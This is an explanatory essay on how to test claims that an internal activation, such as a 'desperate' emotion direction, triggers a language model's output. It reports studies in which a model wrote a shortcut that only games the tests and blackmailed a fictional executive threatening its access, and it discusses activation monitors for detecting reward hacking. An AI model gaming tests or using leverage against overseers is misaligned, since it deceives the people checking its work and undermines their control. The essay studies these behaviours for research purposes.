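# Testing claims that an internal activation triggers a language model's output

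## What a trigger claim says and what would refute it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers often make trigger claims, claims that a particular activation, when it occurs, causes a particular output in some range of contexts.

One example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows, a task with no legitimate solution. They tracked an internal quantity that they had labelled "desperate". It was low during the first attempt, rose as the tests kept failing, and was high when the model wrote a shortcut that works only for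 evenly spaced lists like those in the tests. After the shortcut passed, the quantity fell, apart from one brief rise. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), says that activity patterns related to desperation "can drive the model to take unethical actions". The word "drive" has at least four readings, and an observation that refutes one may not refute another.

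### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that in large models runs to several thousand entries. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer k in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

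h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ denotes the vectors from the layer below. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. In a model that writes from left to right, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the existing vectors, so the vector at each position is a running total of everything the layers have added so far, which researchers call the residual stream.

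After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A complete response or agent run is called a rollout. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce both honest and dishonest rollouts. On the list-summing task, Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 30% of rollouts when its activations were not modified.

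An activation is the set of numbers at one layer and one token position. A direction is a fixed vector v in the same space. The product v·h measures how far an activation h points along v, and researchers interpret it as the strength of a concept. To obtain the "desperate" direction, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations over short stories about desperate characters, subtracted the average across all the emotions they studied, and removed components that also vary in emotionally neutral text.

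A feature is a direction or unit to which researchers have given a meaning. Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict its concept and have causal relevance to it. That standard is sensible, but under it, calling something a "desperation feature" because of recorded activations alone assumes part of what a test of the trigger claim should establish.

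### Four readings of "A triggers O"

Let O be the event that a rollout contains the output in question, here a cheat. Let A be the event that the activation's strength along the direction passes some threshold before the output begins. Defining these events requires choosing the threshold, the layer, the stretch of tokens to examine, and the rule for what counts as cheating. A trigger claim also needs a scope, meaning the models, prompts, contexts and activation strengths it is supposed to cover. A counterexample is a case within that scope that the claim rules out.

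Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing an activation from intervening on it. P(O | A) is the share of rollouts with output O among those in which activation A occurred on its own. P(O | do(A)) is the share when an experimenter forces A to occur and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The two can differ widely. For example, failing tests might raise the "desperate" reading and, by a separate path, make cheating more likely. P(O | A) would then be high even though forcing A would not change the rate of cheating.

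James Woodward's 2003 account of causation, which belongs to the same family of ideas, starts from the principle that if C is genuinely a cause of E, then manipulating C "in the right way" should be a way of changing E, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it. Roughly, this means the manipulation must not affect E by a path that bypasses C. The condition matters for activations because adding a large vector to the residual stream may disturb much besides the labelled concept. Other accounts start from regularities, conditional probabilities, counterfactual dependence or mechanisms, and according to *Metaphysics of Causation* none of them gives a complete reductive analysis. Since "cause" has no single agreed meaning, interpretability researchers have to state which one they intend.

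On the *necessity* reading, O never occurs without A, so P(O | not A) = 0 in every context within the scope. A single rollout in which the model cheats while the "desperate" strength stays below the threshold refutes this claim. The causal version replaces "not A" with do(not A), and a rollout refutes it if the model cheats even though the experimenter holds the strength below the threshold.

The observational version can hold while the causal version fails. An activation that is only a by-product of failing tests could precede every cheat without influencing anything, so the model would keep cheating with the activation's strength held down. The same can happen with an activation that the model does use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a network may have several pathways to the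 same result, so that removing a feature it uses makes no difference.

The *sufficiency* claim is that A always brings O in every context within the scope, so P(O | A) = 1 or, in the causal version, P(O | do(A)) = 1. A rollout with a high "desperate" reading and an honest answer would refute it. Such cases already exist for the causal version. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the "desperate" direction while it ran. At the strongest setting, it cheated in roughly 70% of rollouts across seven impossible coding tasks and stayed honest in the other 30% or so. They never claimed universal sufficiency, but retelling their result as "desperation makes the model cheat" comes close to claiming it.

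*Raised probability.* This is the reading that steering experiments most naturally support. It holds that

P(O | do(A)) − P(O | do(not A)) ≥ δ

for some stated margin δ greater than zero. The claim may concern the average over the scope or each context in it, and the difference is not a technicality: a direction could raise cheating on five tasks, lower it on two, and still show a positive average. Strength needs stating too, because an effect can grow at small doses and shrink at large ones.

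*Mediation.* The last reading concerns ordinary rollouts, in which nobody touches the activations. The prompt changes A, and the change in A is what changes the output. Stating this takes two prompts. Let x be the task with impossible tests and x′ a matched task whose tests an honest program can pass, and write A(x) for the strength that x produces by itself. If A carries the whole effect of the prompt, then

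P(O | x, do(A = A(x′))) = P(O | x′)

If mediation is full, the extra cheating disappears when the model is given the impossible task but the "desperate" strength is held at its level on the possible one. A claim of partial mediation specifies what fraction disappears.

Two kinds of observation count against mediation. The strength of A may be the same on x and x′ although the rates of cheating differ, so A cannot explain the difference. Or the strength may differ, but holding A at A(x′) leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. A direction can fail in either way and still pass the test for raised probability, because an experimenter can change the output by increasing a quantity that never varies on ordinary prompts. The equation also assumes that A is a single quantity that later layers use. A direction that blends a used quantity with an unused one can satisfy the equation even though it violates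 this assumption.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place such claims on Pearl's three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. For example, if an activation predicts when a model will refuse a harmful request, researchers may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activation changes the refusal rate, they may conclude that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Counterfactual claims, which include claims about mediation, concern what would have happened on one particular prompt had the activation been different.

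Joshi and colleagues regard claims on the top rung as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single, fully specified edit, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same random draws and the edit in place. Their concern is stronger when the edit is supposed to represent a concept such as desperation. The rerun then shows what the edit did, but not whether it changed desperation or something correlated with it.

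Some papers also use "necessary" and "sufficient" in a much weaker sense. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), a set of features is sufficient if activating it improves a model's reasoning in one language, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in another. The paper states explicitly that the terms do not have their logical meaning. By the definitions above, both are claims about raised or lowered probability, so a single contrary rollout would not refute either.

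### One failure or many

Necessity and sufficiency, as defined here, are universal claims, so one exception refutes either of them, no matter how many other cases fit. Ten thousand cheating rollouts with a high "desperate" reading are consistent with necessity but don't prove it. A single cheating rollout with a low reading refutes it, provided the reading is correct and the case is within the claim's scope.

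The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples without restriction will produce almost any output if someone runs it often enough. A claim about sampled runs that allows no exceptions is therefore likely to be false simply because of chance. A researcher can avoid this problem by restricting the claim to runs in which the model always picks the most probable token, or by allowing a small stated rate of exceptions.

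By contrast, a single honest rollout does not refute a probabilistic claim. Suppose that forcing A raises the rate of cheating on one task from 30% to 40%. Then 60% of the steered rollouts will still be honest. If the claim is only that A "can increase" cheating, its defender can answer even a long series of honest rollouts by saying that the increase is small. But if the claim specifies the 40% rate, such a series is evidence against it, because twenty independent honest rollouts in a row would have a probability of 0.6²⁰, about one in 27,000.

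The sample also has to be large enough to show that a trigger claim fails. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the output's frequency from 30% to 40%, at the 5% significance level, requires roughly 350 rollouts per condition by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. With twenty per condition, a null result is very weak evidence against the claim.

### Falsifiability and its loopholes

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation. In the 2020 paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt urged interpretability researchers to meet this standard, quoting Popper's warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want". They presented four versions, differing in strength, of a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which are single units that respond mainly to one kind of input.

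The claim that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function rules out nothing, because nobody has said what a foundation would be. The prediction that researchers will find such neurons is testable but explains little. A better hypothesis is that removing them lowers the network's accuracy. The strongest version also predicts how the size of the drop depends on how selective the neurons are. It includes a rival hypothesis, that directions spread across many neurons matter more, and specifies which result would favour that rival.

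Claims about the coding example can be ranked the same way. "Desperation underlies cheating" belongs at the bottom. A claim near the top would predict that holding the strength of the "desperate" direction at its level on solvable tasks will at least halve cheating on seven named tasks, and that doing the same to a random direction will not. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of the field, where a valid mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable and give a step-by-step causal chain.

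Deriving even a precise prediction from a hypothesis requires auxiliary assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the researcher cannot tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. For trigger claims, the assumptions most often in doubt are that the researcher chose the right direction, layer and intervention strength.

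The direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a translation model and imaginary training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would be indistinguishable on such data, though only the first would reveal a bias about professions.

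Emotion directions raise a similar doubt, because they may partly track vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) sorted stories by emotion using averages of static word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context. The averages picked the right one of twelve emotions for 41–51% of stories, against 8.3% for uniform guessing, even though the story writer's instructions banned the emotion words. The experiments tested the method of generating the stories, not Claude's activations, but they make it plausible that a direction drawn from such stories partly tracks vocabulary. If it does, a failed steering test would first cast doubt on the direction's label, and only then on any theory about desperation.

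The layer matters because a model represents different things at different depths. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the amount of Tylenol a user reported taking, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. At the digit that differed, emotion readings showed no systematic difference in early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was clearly higher for the dangerous amount. Someone who tested only early layers would have wrongly concluded that the "terrified" direction does not respond to danger.

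A high dose can make an output less frequent without improving the model's behaviour. In a simulated office where the model could blackmail an executive, steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate at low strength and lowered it at high strength. The transcripts show that at high strength the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The drop in blackmail was therefore misleading as much because of how the output was defined as because of the dose.

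These excuses are hard to judge because they are sometimes correct. A fair excuse should lead to a new prediction that could also fail. If the excuse is that the layer was wrong, the researcher should name the right one and repeat the experiment on fresh prompts. A check beforehand also helps, such as showing that the direction, at the chosen layer and dose, changes an output it is already known to affect.

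Redundancy should be treated more strictly than the other excuses. When a model still cheats after an experimenter has suppressed the strength of the "desperate" direction, a defender may say that a backup pathway took over. If that is true, the direction may still normally mediate cheating, but the rollout has still refuted the causal version of necessity.

The other way to avoid refutation is to narrow the claim after seeing the result. Suppose a model shows a high "desperate" reading on an impossible task, and its output correctly states that the task is impossible. The analyst can reply that the claim covered only tasks that offer a shortcut. This narrower claim may be true, but it is a new claim, and the case that prompted it cannot also confirm it. Under the rule in *Polymorphism Is Rotation (2026)*, a claim that misses a numerical bar set in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to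 a weaker form".

A broad theory can also avoid refutation by changing the activation from case to case. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which "desperate" readings rose before the model cheated on tests, while steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions. Someone who believes that emotion representations drive behaviour can assign a different emotion to each kind of misbehaviour. Peiris objects that this makes the theory difficult to falsify, and prefers the hypothesis that the model represents situations, such as having few options left, which merely correlate with emotional language. The objection is fair if the theory's defender picks the emotion after seeing the behaviour, but weaker if they name the emotion, the behaviour and the size of the effect beforehand. The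 situational hypothesis has to meet the same condition, since an analyst can redescribe a situation as freely as an emotion.

### A model with three numbers

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which activations determine the output, so Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, based on an argument that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The model's whole activation is three numbers, which are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Input A is a text, unrelated to the event A in the formulas above. The output is the second number plus the third, so it is 1 on input A and 0 on input B.

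| | On input A | On input B | Does setting it change the output? | Does it carry the normal difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 0 | No | No |
| Second number | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Third number | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The first number is high exactly when the output is 1, so the observational versions of necessity and sufficiency both hold for it over the two inputs. But an experimenter can set the number to any value without changing the output.

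The second number, by contrast, is 0 on both inputs, so no recording would draw attention to it. Setting it to 1 on input B raises the output from 0 to 1. This intervention works every time, but it doesn't explain why input A normally yields 1. A direction that combines the first and second numbers is even more misleading, because its value distinguishes the inputs and swapping that value between them changes the output, even though neither number normally causes the outputs to differ.

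Only the third number mediates the input's effect on the output. Setting it to 0 on input A lowers the output to 0, and setting it to 1 on input B raises the output to 1. Recordings from these two inputs alone cannot distinguish it from the first number, because the two numbers rise and fall together. An input with the activation (2, 0, 0) would distinguish them, because the first number would be high while the output was 0.

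## Activations recorded around an output

Recordings of a real language model can also contain cases like (2, 0, 0) in the three-number model, where the suspected activation is high but the output doesn't follow. An analyst will find them only by looking at text where the output might not appear. In many analyses, the researcher instead starts with a rollout that contains a striking output and plots a trace, which is the strength of an activation at each token before and after the output.

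### Building the emotion directions

The "desperate" traces use directions that Sofroniew and colleagues built from the model's own stories. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write paragraph-length stories in which a character feels a given emotion, using 171 emotion words and writing twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of about 205,000. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the fiftieth onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They later removed enough of the components that also vary in neutral text to account for half of the variance in that text. Most of the published readings come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

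These readings follow whichever emotion matters for the current phrase, no matter which character has it. The researchers found no convincing sign of a direction that holds a lasting emotional state for the assistant. The top of the colour scale in their plots is the 99th percentile of activation strength within each transcript, so the same dark red may stand for different strengths in a cheating rollout and an honest one.

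### Two transcripts

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the executive about to restrict Alex's access, is having an affair. The "desperate" reading stays at baseline through the instructions, a news item and an email praising Alex. It rises when a colleague mentions seeing Kyle with another woman, jumps at Kyle's reply, "I'm begging you to keep this private," and climbs again when the model learns that the restrictions will start in less than two hours. It is still high in the private reasoning, where the model works out that seven minutes remain and decides to let Kyle know what it has found. It drops when the model answers a friendly email from the chief executive.

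The jump at Kyle's reply shows that the vector also responds to other people's desperation. In their summary for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vector as switching to the assistant's own desperation once the model starts to respond. That may be right, but both readings are projections onto the same vector, so a trace cannot show whose desperation it measures.

On the list-summing task, the reading rose when the model complained about the tests, such as by remarking that the time limit is "extremely strict", and again when it considered detecting whether the input came from Python's `range` function. Similar complaints can also appear in honest rollouts. The paper quotes one from the same task in which the model concludes that the test's expectations may be too strict, but the main text gives no trace for that rollout. Comparison traces would have been easy to collect,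 since the model stayed honest in 70% of unmodified rollouts on this task.

The order of events is also unclear. Some of the highest readings fall on tokens where the model is already planning the shortcut. If the plan caused those high readings, the activation did not produce the plan. The activation is a candidate trigger only if it rises before the first token of the plan, and someone must mark that token without looking at the activation trace.

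### Why cheating rollouts are not enough

Suppose an analyst collects only rollouts that end in a cheat and examines the window before each cheat. These windows can't show whether the activation also occurs when no cheat follows, because the sample excludes those cases.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 rollouts on an impossible task and cheats in 100 of them. The "desperate" reading rises in 90 of the 100 cheating rollouts and 810 of the 900 others, which is 90% of each group.

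| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rose | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Reading did not rise | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The model cheats in 10% of rollouts whether or not the reading rises, so a rise does not help predict cheating. A set of plots would still look impressive, because a rise precedes 90% of the cheats.

The plots of the hundred cheating rollouts are compatible with a strong positive association between a rise in the reading and cheating, with no association, and with a negative one, because they would look the same however often the reading rose in the 900 other rollouts. If it rose in only 90 of those, the cheating rate would be 50% after a rise and about 1% without one. If it rose in all 900, cheating would be less common after a rise (9%) than without one (100%, though from only ten rollouts).

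In the notation of the previous section, with A for the rise and O for the cheat,

P(O | A) = P(A | O) · P(O) / P(A)

The analyst can get P(A | O), which is 0.9 here, from the cheating rollouts, and P(O) by counting them. But P(A), the share of all rollouts in which the reading rises, depends mostly on the rollouts the analyst left out.

Windows selected because they precede cheats can still show that a rise in the reading isn't necessary for cheating. The ten cheats without a rise refute the claim that the model cheats only when the reading rises, and an analyst could find them without looking at any honest rollouts. But these windows can't show that a rise is insufficient for cheating, or whether it makes cheating more likely.

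The same arithmetic applies to monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that spikes in desperation or panic could give an early warning of misbehaviour. A spike doesn't have to cause misbehaviour to be a useful warning, but the rate of false alarms has to be tolerable. If a model cheats once in 1,000 rollouts, and the reading spikes before 90% of cheats and in 5% of other rollouts, fewer than 2% of the spikes will precede a cheat. A spike would still raise the estimated risk of cheating about eighteenfold, which may justify a quick second check on the output but is hardly enough to conclude that the model cheated.

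### Six prompts, fifty rollouts each

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six variants of the blackmail prompt, ran each fifty times, and compared the readings with how often the model blackmailed. They took readings on the prompt, the colon after "Assistant", and the fixed opening of the response, and also averaged readings over the assistant's tokens in each rollout. Prompts that produced more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings. The researchers call the correlation imperfect and conclude only that the representations "may be involved in the behavior".

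This fixes the worst flaw of the single trace, because the 300 rollouts include those in which the model did not blackmail anyone. The colon is also a good place to measure because it comes before the first word of the response, so its position can't depend on what the model does next.

Six prompts are a small sample, even with fifty rollouts each. Fifty rollouts estimate a prompt's blackmail rate to within about 14 percentage points at worst, but the activation reading at the colon is identical in all fifty, so they add no new readings. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

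All rollouts of a prompt share the same reading before the response, so that reading cannot explain why some end in blackmail and others don't. In one scenario from this family, the unmodified model blackmailed in 22% of rollouts, and the other 78% followed the same activations on the prompt. The average reading over the response differs between rollouts, but it includes the tokens of the threat itself. Desperate-sounding reasoning on the way to a threat would also raise that average, even if the direction had no influence on the output.

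The six prompts also differ in more than desperation. Making the threat to Alex more urgent may also change the model's estimate of the stakes, the number of alternatives it identifies, and how much the scenario resembles a test. Any of these could shift both the blackmail rate and the reading, so Peiris can argue that the direction tracks the situation and that the situation drives the blackmail. Six correlated points can't settle that dispute, but a set of sixty prompts that vary urgency and available options independently might.

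The evidence is also limited to an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too readily to blackmail at all. A few rollouts with very low "calm" readings looked like exceptions because the model had emailed the whole company about the affair, which the graders had not counted as blackmail. As with steering towards "angry", the conclusion depends on how researchers define the output, so they should define it before seeing the readings.

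### Other choices that shape a trace

An analyst who includes honest rollouts can still bias the comparison by choosing where each window starts and ends. Emotion readings fluctuate from phrase to phrase, so a longer window is more likely to contain a spike. If each token had an independent 1% chance of starting a spike, a 50-token window would contain at least one 39% of the time, and a 200-token window 87% of the time. An analyst who keeps extending the window back in search of a rise will nearly always find one. The same bias can occur unintentionally if cheating rollouts are longer, which may well be the case when the model tries several honest solutions first.

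Choosing among directions and layers has a similar effect. Anthropic writes in its summary that the "desperate" vector "showed particularly interesting dynamics" in the blackmail test, which suggests that the researchers compared it with others. If so, the strength of the trace as evidence depends on how many they compared. If none of the 171 directions were related to blackmail and all varied independently, a given direction would have a 1 in 720 chance of ranking six prompts in exactly the order of their blackmail rates. The chance that at least one of the 171 would do so is about 21%. Real emotion directions overlap heavily, which lowers that figure, but trying several layers raises it.

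Slow drift can make unrelated quantities appear to move together. A reading at one token usually resembles the reading at the next, so 200 tokens provide far fewer than 200 independent observations. If neighbouring tokens correlate at 0.95 in each of two series, 200 tokens give about as much information about the correlation between the series as ten independent points, by a standard approximation. A correlation of 0.3 would be very strong evidence of a relationship with 200 independent points, but with ten, chance alone produces a correlation at least that strong about 40% of the time.

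Drift is a bigger problem when it follows a trend. Over a long coding session, the context grows, the token budget shrinks and failed attempts accumulate, so any reading that rises with these changes will be high near an event that tends to come late. In an ordinary coding session for which they report no cheating, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" reading rose when the model wrote that it had already used 501,000 tokens. If cheating occurs mostly at the end of long sessions, this trend alone could produce a rise before many instances of it.

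Repeated test failure is the most plausible shared cause of the activation and the cheating, since each failure adds text about failing and rules out another honest approach. An analyst can test part of this explanation from recordings alone by comparing rollouts that have failed the same number of tests. If the activation still predicts cheating among rollouts with three failures, the number of failures can't be the whole explanation. Differences in the kind of failure could still explain the remaining correlation, since a model whose solution misses the time limit by 5% is in a different position from one whose solution misses it by a factor of twenty.

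### The readiness potential

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a trace with the same structure. In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered that a slow negative shift in voltage at the scalp precedes voluntary movements, often by a second or more. The shift, which they called the readiness potential, is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers take the seconds before each movement, align these segments at the moment of movement and average them. Benjamin Libet's later experiments suggested that the brain activity leading to a movement begins at least 300 milliseconds before the person feels an urge to move. Many readers concluded that people become conscious of a decision to move only after their brain has made it.

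Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that a process with no early decision in it can produce the same curve. In their model, a quantity x starts at zero and changes at every time step by

Δx = I − k·x + c·ξ

where I is a constant push towards moving, k is a leak that pulls x back down, ξ is random noise and c sets the size of the noise. (The length of the time step is absorbed into the constants.) The movement begins when x crosses a threshold. In a single simulated trial x wanders up and down. Averaged backwards from the crossing, many such trials form a smooth ramp, because every piece in the average had to end at the threshold. The researchers call this a "backward selection bias". They set the model's parameters from how long people waited before moving, and with those parameters the simulated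 ramp matched the early part of the measured potential closely (r² = 0.96).

They also looked for the fluctuations when participants were not about to move. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked, but on some trials an unpredictable click told them to press at once. They reported any click that came just as they were about to move, and the researchers excluded those trials. If the voltage constantly drifts up and down, the fastest responses should come when it is already close to the threshold. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The researchers state that the study shows a possible explanation of the readiness potential but does not prove it.

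In the model, the fluctuations still matter because a high x makes a movement soon more likely. But a similar rise at another moment could fade without any movement, so a regular ramp in the average doesn't establish an early commitment to move. The argument therefore counts against the claim that the rise is sufficient for a movement, but not against the claim that it makes one more likely.

Travers, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2020), in *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?*, used the average readiness potential as a template and searched background recordings for matches. Most stretches of recording contained several, and they were equally common whether the stretch ended in a voluntary action or came from a condition that did not permit one. However, the events that matched the potential's course over time matched its distribution over the scalp poorly, and the same search found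 matches in simulated noise. The researchers, Schurger among them, concluded that the matches were false positives rather than readiness potentials that occurred without an action, and that the readiness potential may be specific to voluntary action after all. In a language model, two activations can likewise have equal projections on the "desperate" direction and differ in every other respect. Before such a case counts as the activation without the output, someone has to show that it is the same activation in the sense that the claim intends.

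Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, objected that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect and that the constant push I contributes more to the total than the noise does. In their simulations with the 2012 parameters, 52.7% of trials crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the push was still raising the average. They then set the push to zero and lowered the threshold. The waiting times no longer fitted human behaviour, but the backward average kept the typical shape of a readiness potential. Processes with quite different inputs can produce nearly the same ramp, so the ramp's shape is weak evidence of what caused the movements.

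*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, by Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, reports the most direct test, which added trials without a movement. Fifteen people watched slides of nature scenes. On some trials they pressed a button to move on, and on others the slide changed by itself after a delay drawn from the same person's viewing times. Average neural activity before a button press showed the familiar early build-up, but a classifier distinguishing the two kinds of trial stayed near chance until about 0.1 seconds before the press. When the researchers instead compared late windows with an early window from the same trials, as earlier studies had done, the classifier appeared to succeed much earlier, even on simulated noise that contained no signal.

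Reviewers of the study praised the control condition but doubted the conclusion because it relies on a null result from fifteen people. Classification looked slightly better than chance before the last 0.1 seconds, and a method that detects the strong signal at the moment of movement may still miss a weak signal earlier. These objections are fair, but they concern how late the predictive signal begins. They don't affect the demonstration that comparison with an earlier window can produce a false predictive signal.

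### Control windows for language models

Controls are much easier to obtain with a language model than with a person. A researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times, store every activation and fill in all four cells of the table above. Reporting all rollouts takes little more than computing time and storage, at least when the output is reasonably common.

The honest and cheating rollouts should come from the same task. Otherwise, a reading that only separates hard tasks from easy ones will appear to predict cheating. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *HACKTRACE* when they measured how well a monitor detects cheating by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each programming problem, they computed the probability that a randomly chosen cheating rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, then averaged over problems. A useless monitor would get 0.5. Of their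 315 test problems, 239 had rollouts of both kinds and could be included in the average. They also report a version that matches rollouts on both problem and number of turns, which helps control for repeated failure.

Jiang and colleagues' best monitor reached 0.997 at detecting shortcuts. It reads activations from the whole final turn, including the tokens of the shortcut, along with features of the finished code, so its score doesn't show that an activation triggered the shortcut. A test for a trigger would apply the same matching to windows that close before the shortcut begins. This test might require many rollouts. Jiang and colleagues used prompts that encouraged shortcuts, and with a neutral prompt only 0.9% of rollouts contained one, so collecting 100 shortcuts would take about 11,000 rollouts.

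Activations recorded on the same prompts can still differ for reasons other than the output being studied. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of cheating and another on ordinary instructions, then gave both the same prompts. They trained classifiers to tell the two copies' activations apart and tracked the resulting score through the model's written reasoning. In Llama the score started high and declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. They averaged the score over fixed blocks of 64 tokens, so nobody could choose a window to capture a peak. But the training labels recorded only which copy produced the activations, not whether a particular rollout cheated. The score therefore shows when the two copies are easiest to tell apart, which may not be when a cheat begins.

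To test a trigger claim, a researcher needs to fix in advance the direction, the layer, the threshold for a rise, the window length and the method for finding the first token of the cheat. The researcher can choose these on half of the tasks and apply them unchanged to the other half. Honest rollouts have no first token of a cheat, so the researcher also needs a rule for placing their windows. One option is to draw the positions at random from those in cheating rollouts, much as the slides in the experiment changed after delays drawn from the participant's own viewing times. Another is to place each window after the same number of failed tests.

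Epidemiologists address this kind of problem with the case-crossover study, which Malcolm Maclure proposed in 1991. Each person who suffers a sudden event serves as their own control. To find out whether heavy exertion can trigger a heart attack, for example, researchers compare the hour before a person's attack with an earlier hour for the same person. Age, genes and long-standing habits are the same in both hours, so they don't confound the comparison. For a language model, researchers can compare the window just before a cheat with an earlier window in the same rollout, which holds the task and the prompt constant.

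Only rollouts in which the reading rises in one window but not the other affect the estimated odds ratio. In the invented example, the reading might rise only in the window before the cheat in 40 of the 100 cheating rollouts, only in the earlier window in 5, in both windows in 50 and in neither in 5. The rise carries no information about cheating in this example, as the earlier table shows, yet the estimated odds ratio is 40/5 = 8, which looks like strong evidence for a trigger.

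The error arises because the reading drifts upwards in every rollout and the two windows always come in the same order, as in the misleading comparison in the slide experiment. An extension called the case-time-control design corrects for this by taking the same pair of windows from rollouts without the event. Suppose that among the 900 honest rollouts the reading rises only in the later window in 360, only in the earlier one in 45, in both in 450 and in neither in 45. The odds ratio, 360/45, is again 8. Dividing the ratio for cheating rollouts by this one gives 1, so the comparison no longer suggests a trigger. The correction works only if the drift in honest rollouts resembles the drift that cheating rollouts would have had anyway.

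A researcher can also stop a language model's rollout at a position chosen in advance, such as just after the third failed test, and sample a few hundred continuations. They all start from the same text and activations, so the share that cheat estimates the probability of cheating from that point. Repeating this for many rollouts shows whether cheating is more likely when the "desperate" reading at the stopping point is higher. If it is, the reading predicts the output before it begins, though it may only be a proxy for something else in the earlier text.

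## Probes and labels drawn from selected examples

The "desperate" traces start from a direction that researchers had already named. A researcher without such a direction can train a probe to find one. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property of the text or output, such as whether the rollout will end in a cheat.

### Training a probe

The researcher collects many activations and gives each a label, 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

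p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a vector of the same length as h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as well as possible, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on activations that played no part in the training. The vector w is a direction, and w·h is the activation's strength along it.

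A probe's high accuracy on new activations shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model's later layers use it. In the three-number model, the first number never affects the output, yet a probe that reads only this number predicts the output perfectly. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would give the first number twice the weight of the third, because the two inputs differ twice as much in the first. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing it.

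A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover. A more flexible probe might find the information, but it can also learn to do the task itself.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always count as a verb. Knowledge of grammar can't help with these tags, so a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random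 ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one also memorised most of the random tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may therefore be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.
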